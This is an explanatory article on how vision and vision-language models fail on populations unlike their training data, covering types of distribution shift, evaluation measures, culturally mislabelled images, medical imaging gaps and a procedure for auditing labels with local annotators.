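# Vision models on populations they were not trained on: from mislabelled cultural images to medical diagnosis

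## What population shift is and how it makes vision models fail

CLIP, a model that matches photographs to written labels, named household objects less accurately in poor homes than in rich ones. *Pinpointing Why Object Recognition Performance Degrades Across Income Levels and Geographies* (Gustafson, Richards and colleagues, 2023) reports a drop of 25.7%, even though an answer counted as right if the correct name was among the model's five best guesses.

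In *From Adults to Children*, Inácio, Proença and Neves (2026) adapted eight models to read adult chest X-rays. Scores reached about 92% on new adult X-rays but fell to around 78% on children's, on a scale where guessing scores 50%.

Both are cases of population shift, a difference between the people and places in a model's training data and those it is used on. The people in the training data are the source population, and the people the model will be used on are the target population. The problem matters more now that so much work relies on general-purpose vision models, which developers train once on broad collections of images and reuse for many tasks. CLIP, for example, was one of the eight models that Inácio and colleagues adapted to X-rays.

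### From picture to label

An image classifier chooses a label for each picture from a fixed list of categories. Its network turns the pixels into numbers called features, computes a score s_k for each category k from them, and converts the scores into probabilities that add up to one. The probability of category k is exp(s_k) divided by the sum of exp(s) over the whole list. The category with the highest probability becomes the label even when nothing on the list fits the picture, so the classifier can label a groom in wedding clothes as chain mail.

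*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021) introduced CLIP, which can classify images without a fixed list of labels. CLIP has two networks, one for images and one for text, which were trained together to output vectors in the same space. Each training step used a batch of N images with their captions, and training raised the cosine similarity (a measure of how closely two vectors point the same way) of the N matching pairs and lowered it for the N² − N mismatched pairs. With batches of 32,768, each step had about a billion mismatched pairs. To label a new image, the user writes each candidate label as a caption, such as "a photo of a roof", and CLIP returns the caption whose vector is most similar to the image's.

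Researchers call such models vision-language models. The user can change the candidate labels at any time, but the model still learned which patterns of pixels go with the word "roof" from its training set of 400 million captioned web images. Radford and colleagues found those images with search terms based largely on words common in the English Wikipedia.

A multimodal chat model, such as GPT, Gemini or Claude, writes its label as text. Most current models that combine vision and language have three parts, according to *LRCP* (2026): an image encoder, a projector that converts the encoder's output into the format the language model uses for words, and the language model itself. *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026) gives the numbers for Gemma 3, an open model from Google. The encoder cuts each image into 4,096 patches, averaging reduces these to 256 "visual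 tokens", and the tokens go into the prompt alongside the user's words. The language model then writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, so the probability of a whole answer is a product:

P(answer ∣ image, question) = ∏ⱼ P(tokenⱼ ∣ image, question, earlier tokens)

*Beyond Language Modeling* (2026) describes a model that learns from text and images together from the start, though a ready-made encoder still processes the images first.

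All three kinds learn in the same basic way. Training adjusts the network's internal numbers to reduce its average error on the training data, so patterns that appear often have more influence. A pattern that occurs in fifty pictures barely shapes the model compared with one that occurs in a million, because getting it wrong adds almost nothing to the average error.

*Why are Visually-Grounded Language Models Bad at Image Classification?* (Zhang, Unell and colleagues, 2024) found that chat models of the time recognised a category better the more often it had appeared in their training data. The internal features of LLaVA, an open chat model, contained some of the information needed to identify categories, but the model had seen too few examples to use it in its answers. A simple classifier using those features reached 77.1% on a standard test of 1,000 categories, while the best accuracy the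 researchers could get from LLaVA's own output was 47.6%.

Those models are long out of date, but *Impact of Pretraining Word Co-occurrence on Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models* (Qu and Xie, 2025) reports the same dependence on training frequency in CLIP. Qu and Xie generated 200,000 images, each pairing a familiar object with another thing, and compared CLIP's accuracy with how often the two words occurred together in its training captions, relative to chance. Accuracy was 14 points lower for the 5% of images with the least usual pairings than for the 5% with the most usual ones. A much larger version of CLIP only narrowed the gap from 14.8 to 13.4 points, and a similar correlation appeared in LLaVA, which uses CLIP as its encoder. A common object is therefore harder for these models to recognise when it appears beside things it rarely accompanies in the training data, as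 is likely in a kitchen from a country the data neglected.

### What can change between source and target

The joint distribution P(x, y) gives the probability of drawing image x with label y from a collection. Population shift means that the source distribution P_S(x, y), which the training data come from, differs from the target distribution P_T(x, y), which the model is used on. A model learns P_S(y ∣ x), the probability of each label given the image, but its users need P_T(y ∣ x).

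To identify what went wrong, Castro, Walker and Glocker (2020), in *Causality matters in medical imaging*, add a third variable, z, for the physical reality in front of the camera, such as the patient's anatomy or the object in an everyday picture. They then ask whether the image causes the label or the label causes the image, and test this by imagining that the image is edited. If a doctor labels a mole "suspicious" by looking at a photograph, changing the photograph could change the label, so the image causes the label. If the label comes from a biopsy, editing the photograph wouldn't change it, and the disease causes the image.

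The joint distribution breaks into different factors in the two cases:

- Image causes label: P(z) · P(x ∣ z) · P(y ∣ x)
- Label causes image: P(y) · P(z ∣ y) · P(x ∣ z)

One factor appears in both lines, which leaves five distinct ones, and each can change separately.

| Name in Castro and colleagues | What differs | Factor |
|---|---|---|
| Population shift | Who or what is pictured | P(z) |
| Manifestation shift | How a category or disease looks | P(z ∣ y) |
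| Prevalence shift | How common it is | P(y) |
| Acquisition shift | How the image was taken | P(x ∣ z) |
| Annotation shift | How people label the same image | P(y ∣ x) |

Castro and colleagues use "population shift" only for the first row, a change in P(z) when the labels come from the images. The definition given at the start is broader and covers all five rows, whenever the cause is a change of people or places. Other papers use different terms. *Causal Transfer in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) uses "label shift" for a change in P(y) and "concept shift" for a change in P(y ∣ x).

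**Who is pictured.** An app that learned to recognise clothes from photographs of adults may have customers who photograph their children. The medical example in Castro and colleagues is a model that outlines prostate tumours, developed on scans of mostly younger men and then used in a clinic where the patients' ages differ, and so do the size and appearance of the prostate. In theory, this kind of shift is harmless if the training data covers the full range of cases in the target population, because P(y ∣ x) stays the same, since the right outline for a given scan doesn't depend on which other patients are scanned. There is no guarantee for cases outside the range of the training data, and it is doubtful that this range fully covers a neglected population.

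**How a category or disease looks.** Gustafson and colleagues had annotators compare about 14,000 household photographs with three typical images of each object and mark the differences. Roofs, ceilings and diapers differed most between low and high incomes, while pens and phones hardly differed at all. The objects that varied most lost about three times as much accuracy as those that varied least. By contrast, for models that had learned from a large labelled collection, the number of training images of an object said little about accuracy on it. A plausible reading is that thousands of roofs don't help much if they are the wrong roofs. (The "typical" images were the ones an existing model classified most confidently, so the yardstick itself leaned towards the usual training data.)

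*A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases* (Jones and Glocker, 2025) describes how clinics in different places refer patients for ultrasound at different stages of a disease, so scans with the same diagnosis show more advanced disease in one place than in another.

Populations can differ in how common the thing in an image is. Photographs of cassava, for example, are rare in Norway and common in Ghana. In medicine the differences can be large. Jaspers, Caetano and colleagues (2026, *Development and evaluation of CADe systems in low-prevalence setting*) ran a contest to detect early cancerous changes in Barrett's oesophagus, a condition of the lining of the gullet. About one training image in twenty showed such changes, but the organisers scored the entries at a rate of one in a hundred, which is closer to what doctors see in routine checks.

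A change in how common a disease is can make a model's predictions wrong even when the images look the same. Suppose half the training images show disease, and the model correctly gives a certain image an 80% chance of being diseased, or odds of 4 to 1. In a population where one person in a hundred is ill, the starting odds are 1 to 99 instead of 1 to 1. By Bayes' rule, the same image now has odds of 4 to 99, or about a 4% chance of being diseased. A model that still outputs 80% is badly wrong, and no one could detect the error from the image alone.

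Images from a new population may also be taken under different conditions. Poor lighting is an everyday example, and darker images were among those most associated with errors in low-income homes. For the prostate model, the research project used a powerful 3-tesla MRI scanner, while the clinic uses an ordinary 1.5-tesla one. If the younger patients also had the sharper scans, the effects of age and scanner are hard to separate, and the model may learn to predict cancer from image quality, which is one of the shortcuts found in hospital data.

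**How people label it.** A British annotator might write "chips" under a picture that an American would label "fries". In the X-ray study by Inácio and colleagues, three radiologists labelled each adult training image, and a disease counted as present if any of them reported it. Only one radiologist labelled each child's image. Part of the fall from 92% to 78% could therefore come from this difference in labelling rather than from differences between adults' and children's bodies.

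Researchers can also suspect this kind of shift and not find it. Annotators disputed 18.1% of the labels that householders had supplied for the household photographs. Gustafson and colleagues then showed the disputed images to people from six countries. People from the region in the picture rejected the label 49.1% of the time, and outsiders rejected it 46.8% of the time. If local names for things had caused the disputes, outsiders should have rejected the labels far more often.

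Real cases usually mix several shifts. *Multi-site validation of an interpretable model to analyze breast masses* lists the shifts for one model. Patients at Emory University were younger than those at Duke, where the model came from, and patients in a third dataset, from iCAD, were older. Cancers made up 36 of 78 test cases from Duke, 27 of 103 from Emory and 447 of 449 from iCAD. When several shifts occur together, a drop in accuracy can't be attributed to any one of them.

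Guessing the cause of a shift is risky because the right correction depends on it. If only prevalence has changed, a correction like the odds calculation above works. *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI* (2024) warns that the same kind of correction can make a model's probabilities much worse if the images have changed instead. Castro and colleagues argue that there is no general statistical fix for a change in how a disease looks or in how people label it. In those cases, someone may have to relabel the data.

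### The basic measures

Most medical vision models output a score between 0 and 1, and a score above the decision threshold counts as positive. Suppose a model tests 100 ill people and 100 healthy people, and flags 80 of the ill and 10 of the healthy. Its sensitivity, the share of ill people it correctly flags, is 80%. Its false-negative rate, the share of ill people it misses, is 20%. Its specificity, the share of healthy people it correctly clears, is 90%. Lowering the threshold flags more ill people but also more healthy ones. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) argues that doctors should set the threshold by the medical consequences of each error, not by whatever maximises a statistic. The positive predictive value, the share of flagged people who are ill, also depends on prevalence, which is how common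 the illness is among the people tested.

The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that the model gives a randomly chosen ill person a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one. It doesn't depend on a threshold. Guessing gives an AUROC of 50%, and a perfect model gives 100%. The 92% for adults and 78% for children are AUROCs averaged over five labels.

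The AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it does not measure calibration, which is how closely the predicted probabilities match the actual frequencies. If a model is well calibrated, about 20% of the people to whom it gives a 20% risk are ill. Van Calster and colleagues point out that dividing every probability from an ovarian cancer model by 100 would leave its AUROC unchanged, although even women at extreme risk would then appear safe. A pure prevalence shift also makes the probabilities wrong without changing the AUROC, as with the 80% that should have been 4%.

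### How a good average hides a failing group

Suppose a model is right 95% of the time for nine tenths of its users and 60% of the time for the rest. Its overall accuracy is 0.9 × 95 + 0.1 × 60 = 91.5%. Someone who saw only this figure couldn't tell that the model gets 40% of pictures wrong for the smaller group, eight times the error rate for everyone else. If the smaller group made up only 1% of the test, overall accuracy would rise to 94.65% without the model improving for either group.

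High accuracy can also be misleading when a disease is rare. One team in the Barrett's contest reported 97.25% accuracy on images it had held back from training, yet its model found only 66% of the cancerous changes. About 95% of the images showed no such changes, so a program that called every image healthy would have been about 95% accurate.

Oakden-Rayner, Dunnmon and colleagues (2019), in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, named the problem hidden stratification and found performance differences of up to 20% on medically important subsets. Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2026), in *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI*, trained a model to detect enlarged hearts on chest X-rays, and it was right on 87% of test images. Its accuracy ranged from 80% to 94% across groups defined by recorded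 patient traits, such as age, sex and race, or image features, such as the angle of the X-ray. An algorithm that didn't use this information sorted similar images into 15 groups, and the model's accuracy in the worst group was 61%.

The types of error the model made were more worrying than its accuracy. In one group, mostly heavy men, it was right 89% of the time, slightly above its average, but caught only about 10% of the enlarged hearts. In the group where it was 61% accurate, it flagged nearly everyone, healthy or ill. The grouping method may partly explain this second result, because the algorithm formed the groups using the model's own predictions and so could put images with high scores together. The first result is harder to explain this way, though the estimate is rough because the group contained few enlarged hearts.

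A model does not always do worst on the smallest group. Roller, Hahn and colleagues (2025), in *One Size Fits None*, tested a model that predicts deaths in intensive care from patient records rather than images. Its AUROC was 0.86 for Black patients, who made up 9% of the data, 0.91 for Asian patients (2%) and 0.97 for Hispanic patients (3%). Some of the spread is chance, because the groups are so small. The model did significantly better for White patients than for Black patients, but its scores for White patients did not differ significantly from those for Asian or Hispanic patients.

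## How images from other cultures get mislabelled

You can start testing how a model will do on a new population by showing it pictures from that population and reading the labels. This takes an afternoon and no statistics. It also shows whether a wrong label is vague or insulting, which an accuracy figure hides because it counts both as errors.

### Grooms, brides, soap and slums

Shankar, Halpern and colleagues (2017), in *No Classification without Representation*, asked crowd workers in Hyderabad, India, to find web pictures that matched a list of labels, including "groom", and showed a community they identified with. The researchers then tested two public classifiers on the pictures, one trained on ImageNet (about 1.2 million images in 1,000 categories) and one on the larger Open Images. Both gave the Hyderabad grooms much lower scores for "groom" than they gave the grooms in the standard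 test images. The ImageNet classifier was likely to label the Hyderabad grooms "chain mail", a type of armour, and labelled others "cloth", "academic gown" or "vestment".

Shankar and colleagues also made saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most affect the output. In every case they looked at, the map highlighted the face, even though most of the wrong labels named clothing. This casts doubt on the idea that the network mistook embroidery for metal rings. They found the result surprising and offered no explanation, so the cause of the error is unclear.

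The test may have been too easy because the crowd workers used web search. Search engines rely partly on image classifiers, so the grooms that are hardest to classify may never have appeared in the results. The workers also struggled to find anyone from their own community for some labels, such as "infielder" (a baseball position) and "Captain America".

There is less evidence for the similar story about brides. In *Design AI so that it's fair*, a comment in *Nature*, Zou and Schiebinger (2018) printed photographs of two brides. They report that computer vision algorithms labelled a traditional American bride in white "bride", "dress", "woman" and "wedding", and a North Indian bride "performance art" and "costume". They don't name the model, and they credit the result to Shankar and colleagues, whose paper describes grooms and contains no such labels for a bride. The example is a good illustration,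 but its sourcing is too weak for it to be cited as a measurement.

Vision models also mislabel everyday objects. *Does Object Recognition Work for Everyone?* (DeVries, Misra and colleagues, 2019) tested five commercial services and one research model on Dollar Street, a collection of photographs of household items from 264 homes in 54 countries. One photograph showed soap in a Nepali home with an income of $288 a month. All six systems labelled it "food". Microsoft's service added "cheese", "bread", "cake" and "sandwich", Amazon's added "burger", and Clarifai's added "delicious".

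Soap from a British home with an income of $1,890 a month got more sensible labels, such as "sink", "toilet" and "bathroom accessory", but these describe the room. Among the labels that DeVries and colleagues print for this picture, IBM Watson's "soap dispenser" came closer, though Watson also returned "gas tank". The systems seem to have recognised a bathroom and chosen labels that fit it. They don't have that context when soap is kept elsewhere, or when a toothbrush is in a home without a bathroom.

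*Digital divides in scene recognition* (Greene, Josyula and colleagues, 2024) tested six networks on about 1,200 Dollar Street photographs of bathrooms, bedrooms, kitchens and living rooms. The networks had learned to name scenes from a database called Places. Nine of its categories would be unwelcome labels for a home: burial chamber, catacomb, cemetery, jail cell, junkyard, landfill, mausoleum, ruin and slum. At least one of the nine was among a network's top five guesses for 27% of the images, and this happened more often the poorer the family was. A user who sees only the top guess would see these labels less often, since a fifth guess can have a very low probability.

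### Why the labels come out wrong

The simplest cause of mislabelling is that the classifier's list of labels doesn't include the right one. Shankar and colleagues note that ImageNet's 1,000 categories include "groom" but nothing that corresponds to "woman", so a classifier limited to those categories has to label a photograph of a woman as something else. The problem is worse for objects from outside the English-speaking world. The *molinillo*, a Mexican whisk that appears in the benchmark *From Local Concepts to Universals* (2024), has no everyday English name, so a list of common English nouns will leave it out.

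Most public image collections began with such lists. According to DeVries and colleagues, developers typically took English nouns, for instance from the word database WordNet, and searched sites such as Flickr for images with those tags. The collections therefore had no category for a garment, utensil or festival without an English word, and they missed photographs tagged only in Hindi. Even exact translations bring up visibly different pictures, as the researchers found when they searched Flickr for English nouns and then for their Hindi translations. A model trained on the results of an English search for "wedding" mostly learns what people who write in English call a wedding. The search terms behind CLIP's training images were also largely English.

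Some labels describe an object's use instead of its appearance. In Dollar Street, the pictures labelled "refrigerator" from some poorer homes show pots and pans in which people keep things cool. The pot's appearance doesn't reveal this use, though something else in the picture might. A model that has learned to recognize refrigerators as tall white boxes will miss it, and so would most human visitors.

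Grooms and soap are mislabelled for a different reason. The model has a label for each but has learned only its Western form. *From Local Concepts to Universals* shows the same problem when models are given a word and have to find matching pictures. The study gathered 3,000 images from 50 countries, 60 for each country, and had seven vision-language models retrieve the best matches for 20 concepts found in every culture. The models mostly returned eggs, sausages and toast for "breakfast", and favoured white dresses for "wedding" even when the pictures came from the Middle East.

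The benchmark's own diversity score missed this. It uses the entropy of the countries among the top k images:

diversity@k = −(1 / log m) · Σᵢ pᵢ log pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of the k images that come from country i, and m is the number of countries among them. All seven models scored above 90 out of 100. But the score depends only on where the images come from, so a Lebanese wedding photograph counts as Lebanese even if it shows a Western dress. Dividing by log m also inflates the score, since five American weddings and five Canadian ones would get a perfect 100.

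A label can also be true but too generic to be of much use. Yotolembah, Yudistira and Setyawan (2026), in *Zero-Shot Captioning for Cultural Heritage*, collected 3,800 photographs of traditional clothing from all 38 Indonesian provinces, with descriptions by anthropologists and textile scholars. One photograph shows a couple from Aceh in wedding dress. The expert description names the groom's *Linto Baro* outfit and *Meukutop* headdress, and the bride's *kebaya* and gold *songket*. The captioning model BLIP produced "a couple in matching red outfits posing for a photo". Five knowledgeable raters gave BLIP's captions 3.8 out of 5 for fluency and 3.1 for cultural accuracy. BLIP is an old model, but newer models have also given generic answers of this kind.

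Other labels are specific but credit the object to the wrong culture. In *Pothen*, Jiang, Kabir and colleagues (2026) asked nine models about objects from two American museums. One object was a butter pat, a small dish that the Union Porcelain Works made in the United States in 1885. GPT-4.1-mini called it European, Qwen-VL-Max called it Japanese and Pixtral-12B called it Chinese. All three answers follow the style of the dish, which is a reasonable way to guess but fails when people copy styles from other cultures.

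Finally, a label can demean the people it describes, whether or not it is accurate. "Slum" is a clear example, and "costume" for a bride's wedding clothes is a milder one. Developers can delete an offensive word from a list of labels, but the association may remain in the model's features. Greene and colleagues compared CLIP's vectors for the home photographs with its vectors for 20 positive and 20 negative words. Photographs from poorer families lay closer to the negative words, which included "grief" and "stink". The effect was modest, and family income and national development together explained about 16% of the variation in scores on this comparison. A search engine or filter that uses CLIP's vectors could still reproduce the association without displaying an offensive word.

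### What newer models get right and wrong

Multimodal chat models write their own labels, so a missing category no longer makes them choose an absurd one. Demeaning labels have also become much rarer. When Greene and colleagues gave the same home photographs to GPT-4V, an OpenAI chat model from 2023, it used a potentially offensive term for 3% of the photographs from the least developed countries and none from the most developed. The comparison with the older networks isn't quite fair, because they had five guesses per picture, but the drop is large.

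GPT-4V instead gave vague labels, such as "room" or "dwelling", for 37% of the photographs from the least developed countries, against 5% for the most developed. Perhaps the model uses a broader word when its confidence is low, or perhaps OpenAI trained it to avoid giving offence. The study's results don't show which explanation is right. Either way, the family in the poorer home gets a less informative description.

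Festivals show the same retreat into generic answers. Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Seeing Symbols, Missing Cultures*, showed nine models, including GPT-4o and Claude 4 Opus, 77 pictures of fire. The models recognised Burning Man, the American desert festival, in 60% to 100% of its pictures. None of them recognised Huobajie, the torch festival of the Yi people in China, in any picture according to the paper's table of results, and the best score for the Iranian festival Sadeh was 14%. A typical wrong answer was "bonfire festival". (The paper also prints a GPT-4o answer that names Huobajie correctly, which is hard to square with the table.)

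The researchers describe this as a Western bias, but their results only partly support that. The best score on Samhuinn, a Scottish fire festival, was 10%, about as bad as on Sadeh, while GPT-4o reached 43% on Peru's Inti Raymi. How well known a festival is on the English-language internet would explain the pattern better than where it is held.

Ten of the 77 pictures showed emergencies, and some of the answers about them were dangerous. Qwen2.5-VL 72B got three of the ten wrong, including a wildfire that it mistook for Guy Fawkes Night, the British bonfire celebration. GPT-4o and Claude 4 Opus got all ten right. The researchers asked every model to name "the cultural event or tradition" in the picture, which makes this mistake more likely. They meant the wording as a stress test, and users do ask leading questions.

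Food remains difficult for vision models. Earlier benchmarks found models weaker on food and drink than on clothing and rituals, according to *Are Vision Language Models Cross-Cultural Theory of Mind Reasoners?* (2025). *World in a Frame* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2025) tested ten models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on 247 foods from 30 countries, asking for the name of each dish and the country most closely associated with it. The two proprietary models did substantially better than the eight open ones. When the models got the country wrong, they often attributed African and Asian dishes to India or China, and European and North American dishes to the United States.

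Kim and colleagues then used AI image editors to put a street or landmark from another part of the world behind each dish. Accuracy at identifying the dish's country fell by up to 14 percentage points. Other tests added a second dish to the table. Across all the distractions, 15% of answers changed to the distracting item's country and another 12% to a country on the same continent. Gemini was more accurate than GPT-5 but easier to mislead. As with the British bathroom six years earlier, the surroundings influenced the label, so models will probably mislabel some photos of Ghanaian food cooked by a Ghanaian family in London.

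The bias towards famous countries also appears outside food. In *Uncovering Cultural Representation Disparities in Vision-Language Models*, Kadiyala, Gupta and colleagues (2025) asked six models where photographs came from, using 100 pictures from each of 211 countries. They conclude that the models favour much-photographed countries such as India and the United States rather than the West as a whole. The models did better on South Asian pictures than on North American ones. They named the right country 27.7% of the time when they answered freely, 76.1% when they chose from five random countries, and 63.1% when the wrong options were neighbouring or culturally similar countries. Many of the pictures would be hard even for a local to place, so the differences between these figures are more informative than the low first figure.

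Museum objects are even harder for models to identify. Jiang and colleagues gave nine models pictures of 750 objects and asked for the title, culture, period, place of origin and maker of each. The models got the culture right for 44% to 65% of the objects, but all five answers right for only 2% to 8%. GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-5.4-mini scored 12.6 to 32.2 points lower on culture, period and origin when given the title and the museum's name instead of the picture, so they do use the picture. The models have trouble combining details into a consistent answer. For example, Qwen3-VL-Flash correctly named the Union Porcelain Works, an American company, as the maker of a dish but placed the dish in France or Germany. Most of the nine were small or cheap models, and bigger ones would probably do better. Eight of the nine models got all five answers right most often for East Asian objects, and five did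 so least often for European ones, so non-Western objects did not fare worst.

Leading models of 2026 still misread some ordinary pictures, and the mistakes matter more when a user asks for advice. For *Pluralis v0.1* (Parrish, Shinde and colleagues, 2026), people in six Asian countries wrote short questions to go with everyday pictures. One question, about a picture of a clock, is "Should I gift this?" Giving a clock is harmless in most places but taboo in Chinese culture, because the phrase for it sounds almost the same as the phrase for attending a funeral. When the researchers tested leading models on part of the collection, some answers misidentified the object in ways that could lead to harm, and others missed its local meaning.

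Models can now mostly handle easy naming tasks, so researchers have started testing whether they understand what a picture means. A model may recognise plum blossoms in a Chinese ink painting but miss that they stand for resilience. *VULCA-BENCH* (Yu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) contains 7,410 pairs of artworks and expert critiques from eight traditions. In pilot tests, models did consistently worse on symbolism, history and philosophy than on what is visible.

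*NORMVIZ* (Yerukola, Harel-Canada and colleagues, 2026) tested models on social norms. One pair of pictures shows a guest in Japan giving a plate with four koi on it, which is offensive because "four" sounds like "death", and a plate with three, which is fine. Models had to classify each picture as meaningful, inappropriate or neutral, and got credit only if both answers were right. Random guessing would succeed on about 11% of pairs. The best of 21 models, Gemini 3 Flash, got 25.3% right. GPT-5.2 got 22.7%, and 45.3% when it read descriptions instead of seeing the pictures. So part of the difficulty lies in seeing, but GPT-5.2 still failed on more than half of the pairs when it was told what they showed. A small open model, Qwen2.5-VL 7B, beat GPT-5.2, which is some reason to doubt the test. About 93% of the pictures were also generated or edited with AI.

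None of these tests repeats the one on Hyderabad grooms, and none covers the flagship models of late 2026. The results suggest that insulting and absurd labels have become rare in chat models, but vague labels and wrong attributions have not.

### When the label itself is in dispute

Some of these "errors" are only disagreements about words. A model that answers "pot" when the Dollar Street label is "refrigerator" has described the picture correctly, and a scoring rule that marks it wrong is measuring knowledge of the household. Many dishes belong to several countries, but Kim and colleagues accepted only one country for each, so some of the confusion they found between neighbouring countries may reflect the dishes' shared history. That does not explain why African dishes were attributed to India.

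People often disagree about how specific a label should be. In *Many Dialects, Many Languages, One Cultural Lens* (Sayeedi, Sayeedi and colleagues, 2026), five native Bengali speakers labelled 1,152 pictures of Bengali life. They agreed well overall, but their disagreements were often about how much cultural detail to include. If Bengalis accept both "farmer with oxen" and "traditional ploughing in rural Bengal", it is hard to fault a model for choosing the shorter label.

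"Slum" was a wrong answer under any definition of the word, because the photographs showed rooms and the task was to name the room. We can therefore judge the networks without settling the more heated argument about the word itself. Greene and colleagues note that scholars have no universal definition of "slum" and object that it marginalises people in poverty. Someone might reply that city planners use it to describe real districts, and that banning it won't improve anyone's housing.

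Who checks the labels also matters. All the people who checked them for DeVries and colleagues lived in the United States, though the researchers thought this had very little effect. The comparison by Gustafson and colleagues also suggests a small effect, since people from the region in a picture rejected disputed labels about as often as outsiders did. But those pictures showed household objects, and an outsider can recognise a roof more easily than a *Meukutop*.

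The museum study gives some idea of how much disputes could explain. Two human judges agreed about 95% of the time on whether a model had the culture right, but only 82% on the title. Leaving out the title raises the share of completely correct answers from 6% to 13%, so 87% still have something wrong.

### Auditing labels with local annotators

A small team could run an audit that combines the methods behind these benchmarks. Suppose a company wants a chat model to describe second-hand household goods for customers in Nepal.

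1. Ask people there to photograph things in their own homes. Web searches bring back the pictures that existing classifiers already handle. Collect the same kinds of object from the source population too, because otherwise nobody can tell whether the model fails on Nepali soap or on all soap.

2. Recruit at least three annotators from the community in question, and give them a short qualifying test, as Yerukola and colleagues did. Before they see any output from the model, each annotator writes down the local name of the object, an English name if there is one, the broadest term that would still be useful, and what the household uses it for. The last entry takes care of the pots that serve as refrigerators. The annotators also list words that would offend the owner.

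3. Check how far the annotators agree. The usual measure is Cohen's kappa, κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e), where p_o is the observed rate of agreement between two people and p_e is the rate expected by chance. If they agree on 90% of the pictures and chance would give 50%, κ is 0.8. The Bengali annotators reached 0.87. In the art study by Yu, Yang and colleagues, κ was 0.80 for what is visible and 0.72 for symbolism, history and philosophy, so an audit should expect less agreement on meaning than on objects. Where people still disagree after discussion, keep both labels and accept either.

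4. Run the model as customers will use it, with free answers and in their own language or dialect. Multiple-choice questions flatter a model, as the country test showed. So does standard language: Sayeedi and colleagues found that performance dropped when they switched from standard Bangla to regional dialects, especially for captions. Ask "What is in this picture?" and, separately, try a few leading questions of the kind real people ask.

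5. Have two annotators sort every answer as right, too general, wrong, credited to the wrong culture, or demeaning, with a third to settle differences. Another AI model can take over part of the sorting once its verdicts match the annotators' on a sample. The automatic judge that Jiang and colleagues chose agreed with people on 89% of their decisions.

6. Look for the cause of any error that keeps coming back by changing one thing at a time. Photograph the soap on a plain surface, and if the label becomes right, the surroundings were to blame. With a model like CLIP, add the local name to the candidate labels, and if the model now picks it, the list was too short. With a chat model, replace the picture with a written description. If the model still can't name the object, it probably lacks the knowledge, and a better camera won't help.

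7. Decide beforehand which errors would stop the launch, and collect enough pictures to find them. If 100 pictures produce no demeaning label, the true rate could still be as high as 3%, since at that rate a run of 100 clean answers has about a 5% chance (0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.048). A vague description of a chair can wait for the next version, but a single bar of soap labelled as food should hold up the launch.

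## Measuring how much worse a model does on a new population

An audit of labels shows what kinds of mistakes a model makes on a new population, but not how much more often it makes them there than elsewhere. That requires a performance gap, the difference between two groups in a stated measure such as accuracy. The gap is easy to calculate, but it is harder to make sure that it comes from the people and places rather than from luck or from how the pictures were collected and labelled.

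### Two collections of photographs

Dollar Street, the source of the Nepali soap image, began as a project by the non-profit Gapminder to show how people live at different incomes. Professional and volunteer photographers took the pictures in people's homes. The research version has 38,479 images from 63 countries, each with the household's location and income. According to *Bridging the Digital Divide* (2023), "income" means what the household reports consuming over a year, adjusted for household size and expressed per month. It ranges from $27 to $19,671.

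For *GeoDE*, Ramaswamy, Lin and colleagues (2023) instead commissioned new photographs. More than 4,500 paid workers in six regions photographed 40 kinds of object, from stoves to storefronts, producing 61,940 images spread almost evenly over objects and regions. Each picture had to show one well-lit, unobstructed object that filled at least a quarter of the frame, and three pictures of bags had to show three different bags. Staff checked every image. The work cost about $54,000, or 87 cents a picture.

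Because of these rules, dim rooms and tiny objects are unlikely to explain a gap between regions on GeoDE, so most of it should come from how the objects look. Dollar Street has no such rules. *DIG In* (2023) points out that Dollar Street leans towards poor and remote homes and sets no minimum object size, so a gap there reflects lighting, clutter and distance as well as the object's appearance. That makes it worse for finding causes but probably closer to real use, since customers don't follow photography instructions. It also covers people GeoDE can't, because every GeoDE photographer needed a smartphone.

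Neither GeoDE nor Dollar Street represents a whole continent. GeoDE's African images come mostly from Egypt, Nigeria and South Africa. Dollar Street has 45 images from Canada and 4,704 from India, according to *Culture Affordance Atlas* (2025). A company that collects its own pictures in Ghana should therefore include rich and poor homes in both towns and villages.

### Labels and leaks

DeVries and colleagues scored models against the householders' labels in Dollar Street by having people judge whether any of a system's five best guesses matched. Goyal, Romero-Soriano and colleagues (2022), in *Fairness Indicators for Systematic Assessments of Visual Feature Extractors*, instead mapped the labels to 94 ImageNet categories so that a computer could do the scoring. They also found the same photograph filed under several labels, and counted any of those labels as correct.

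The way a dataset defines an object can remove the hardest cases from a test. GeoDE received too few photos of stoves until it defined a stove as "any cooking surface either electric, gas, induction". This solved the shortage, but taken literally, the definition excludes wood and charcoal stoves, which are among the ones a model is most likely to get wrong. *Culture Affordance Atlas* instead labels objects by what people do with them. GPT-4o described the function behind each of Dollar Street's 270 labels, and 21 people in seven countries checked a sample. Labels like these would cover pots used as refrigerators.

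The test pictures also have to be new to the model, because a model that had memorised them could look equally good on every population. This is hard to guarantee for general-purpose models, since any picture that was ever online may be in the training data, and outsiders can rarely inspect it. Developers can search their own data for copies, as Wang, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues (2025) did in *Scaling Pre-training to One Hundred Billion Data for Vision Language Models*, where they removed images used in more than 90 common tests. Ramaswamy and colleagues commissioned new photographs for GeoDE partly to avoid this problem, but they expected the pictures to stay unseen only for a while, and the dataset has now been public for years. The safest test set consists of recent photographs that have never been put online.

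### What the tests found

DeVries and colleagues ran the first large test of this kind in February 2019, on the systems that labelled the soap as food. They sorted the Dollar Street pictures by household income into groups of about 2,370. Averaged over the six systems, accuracy was about 10 points lower in homes with less than $50 a month than in homes with more than $3,500. (A misprint in the paper's introduction gives the *error rate* as lower in the poorest homes.) Accuracy was also about 15 points lower in Somalia and Burkina Faso than in the United States. The income comparison is more reliable than the country comparison because each country contributes few homes.

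Goyal and colleagues later found larger gaps on the same collection, about 25 points between low and high incomes and 20 between Africa and Europe. Their study tested different models, divided the incomes differently and didn't have people judge whether a guess was close enough, so the larger gaps don't mean that models had got worse. Gaps from two studies are comparable only if the pictures, groups and scoring rules match.

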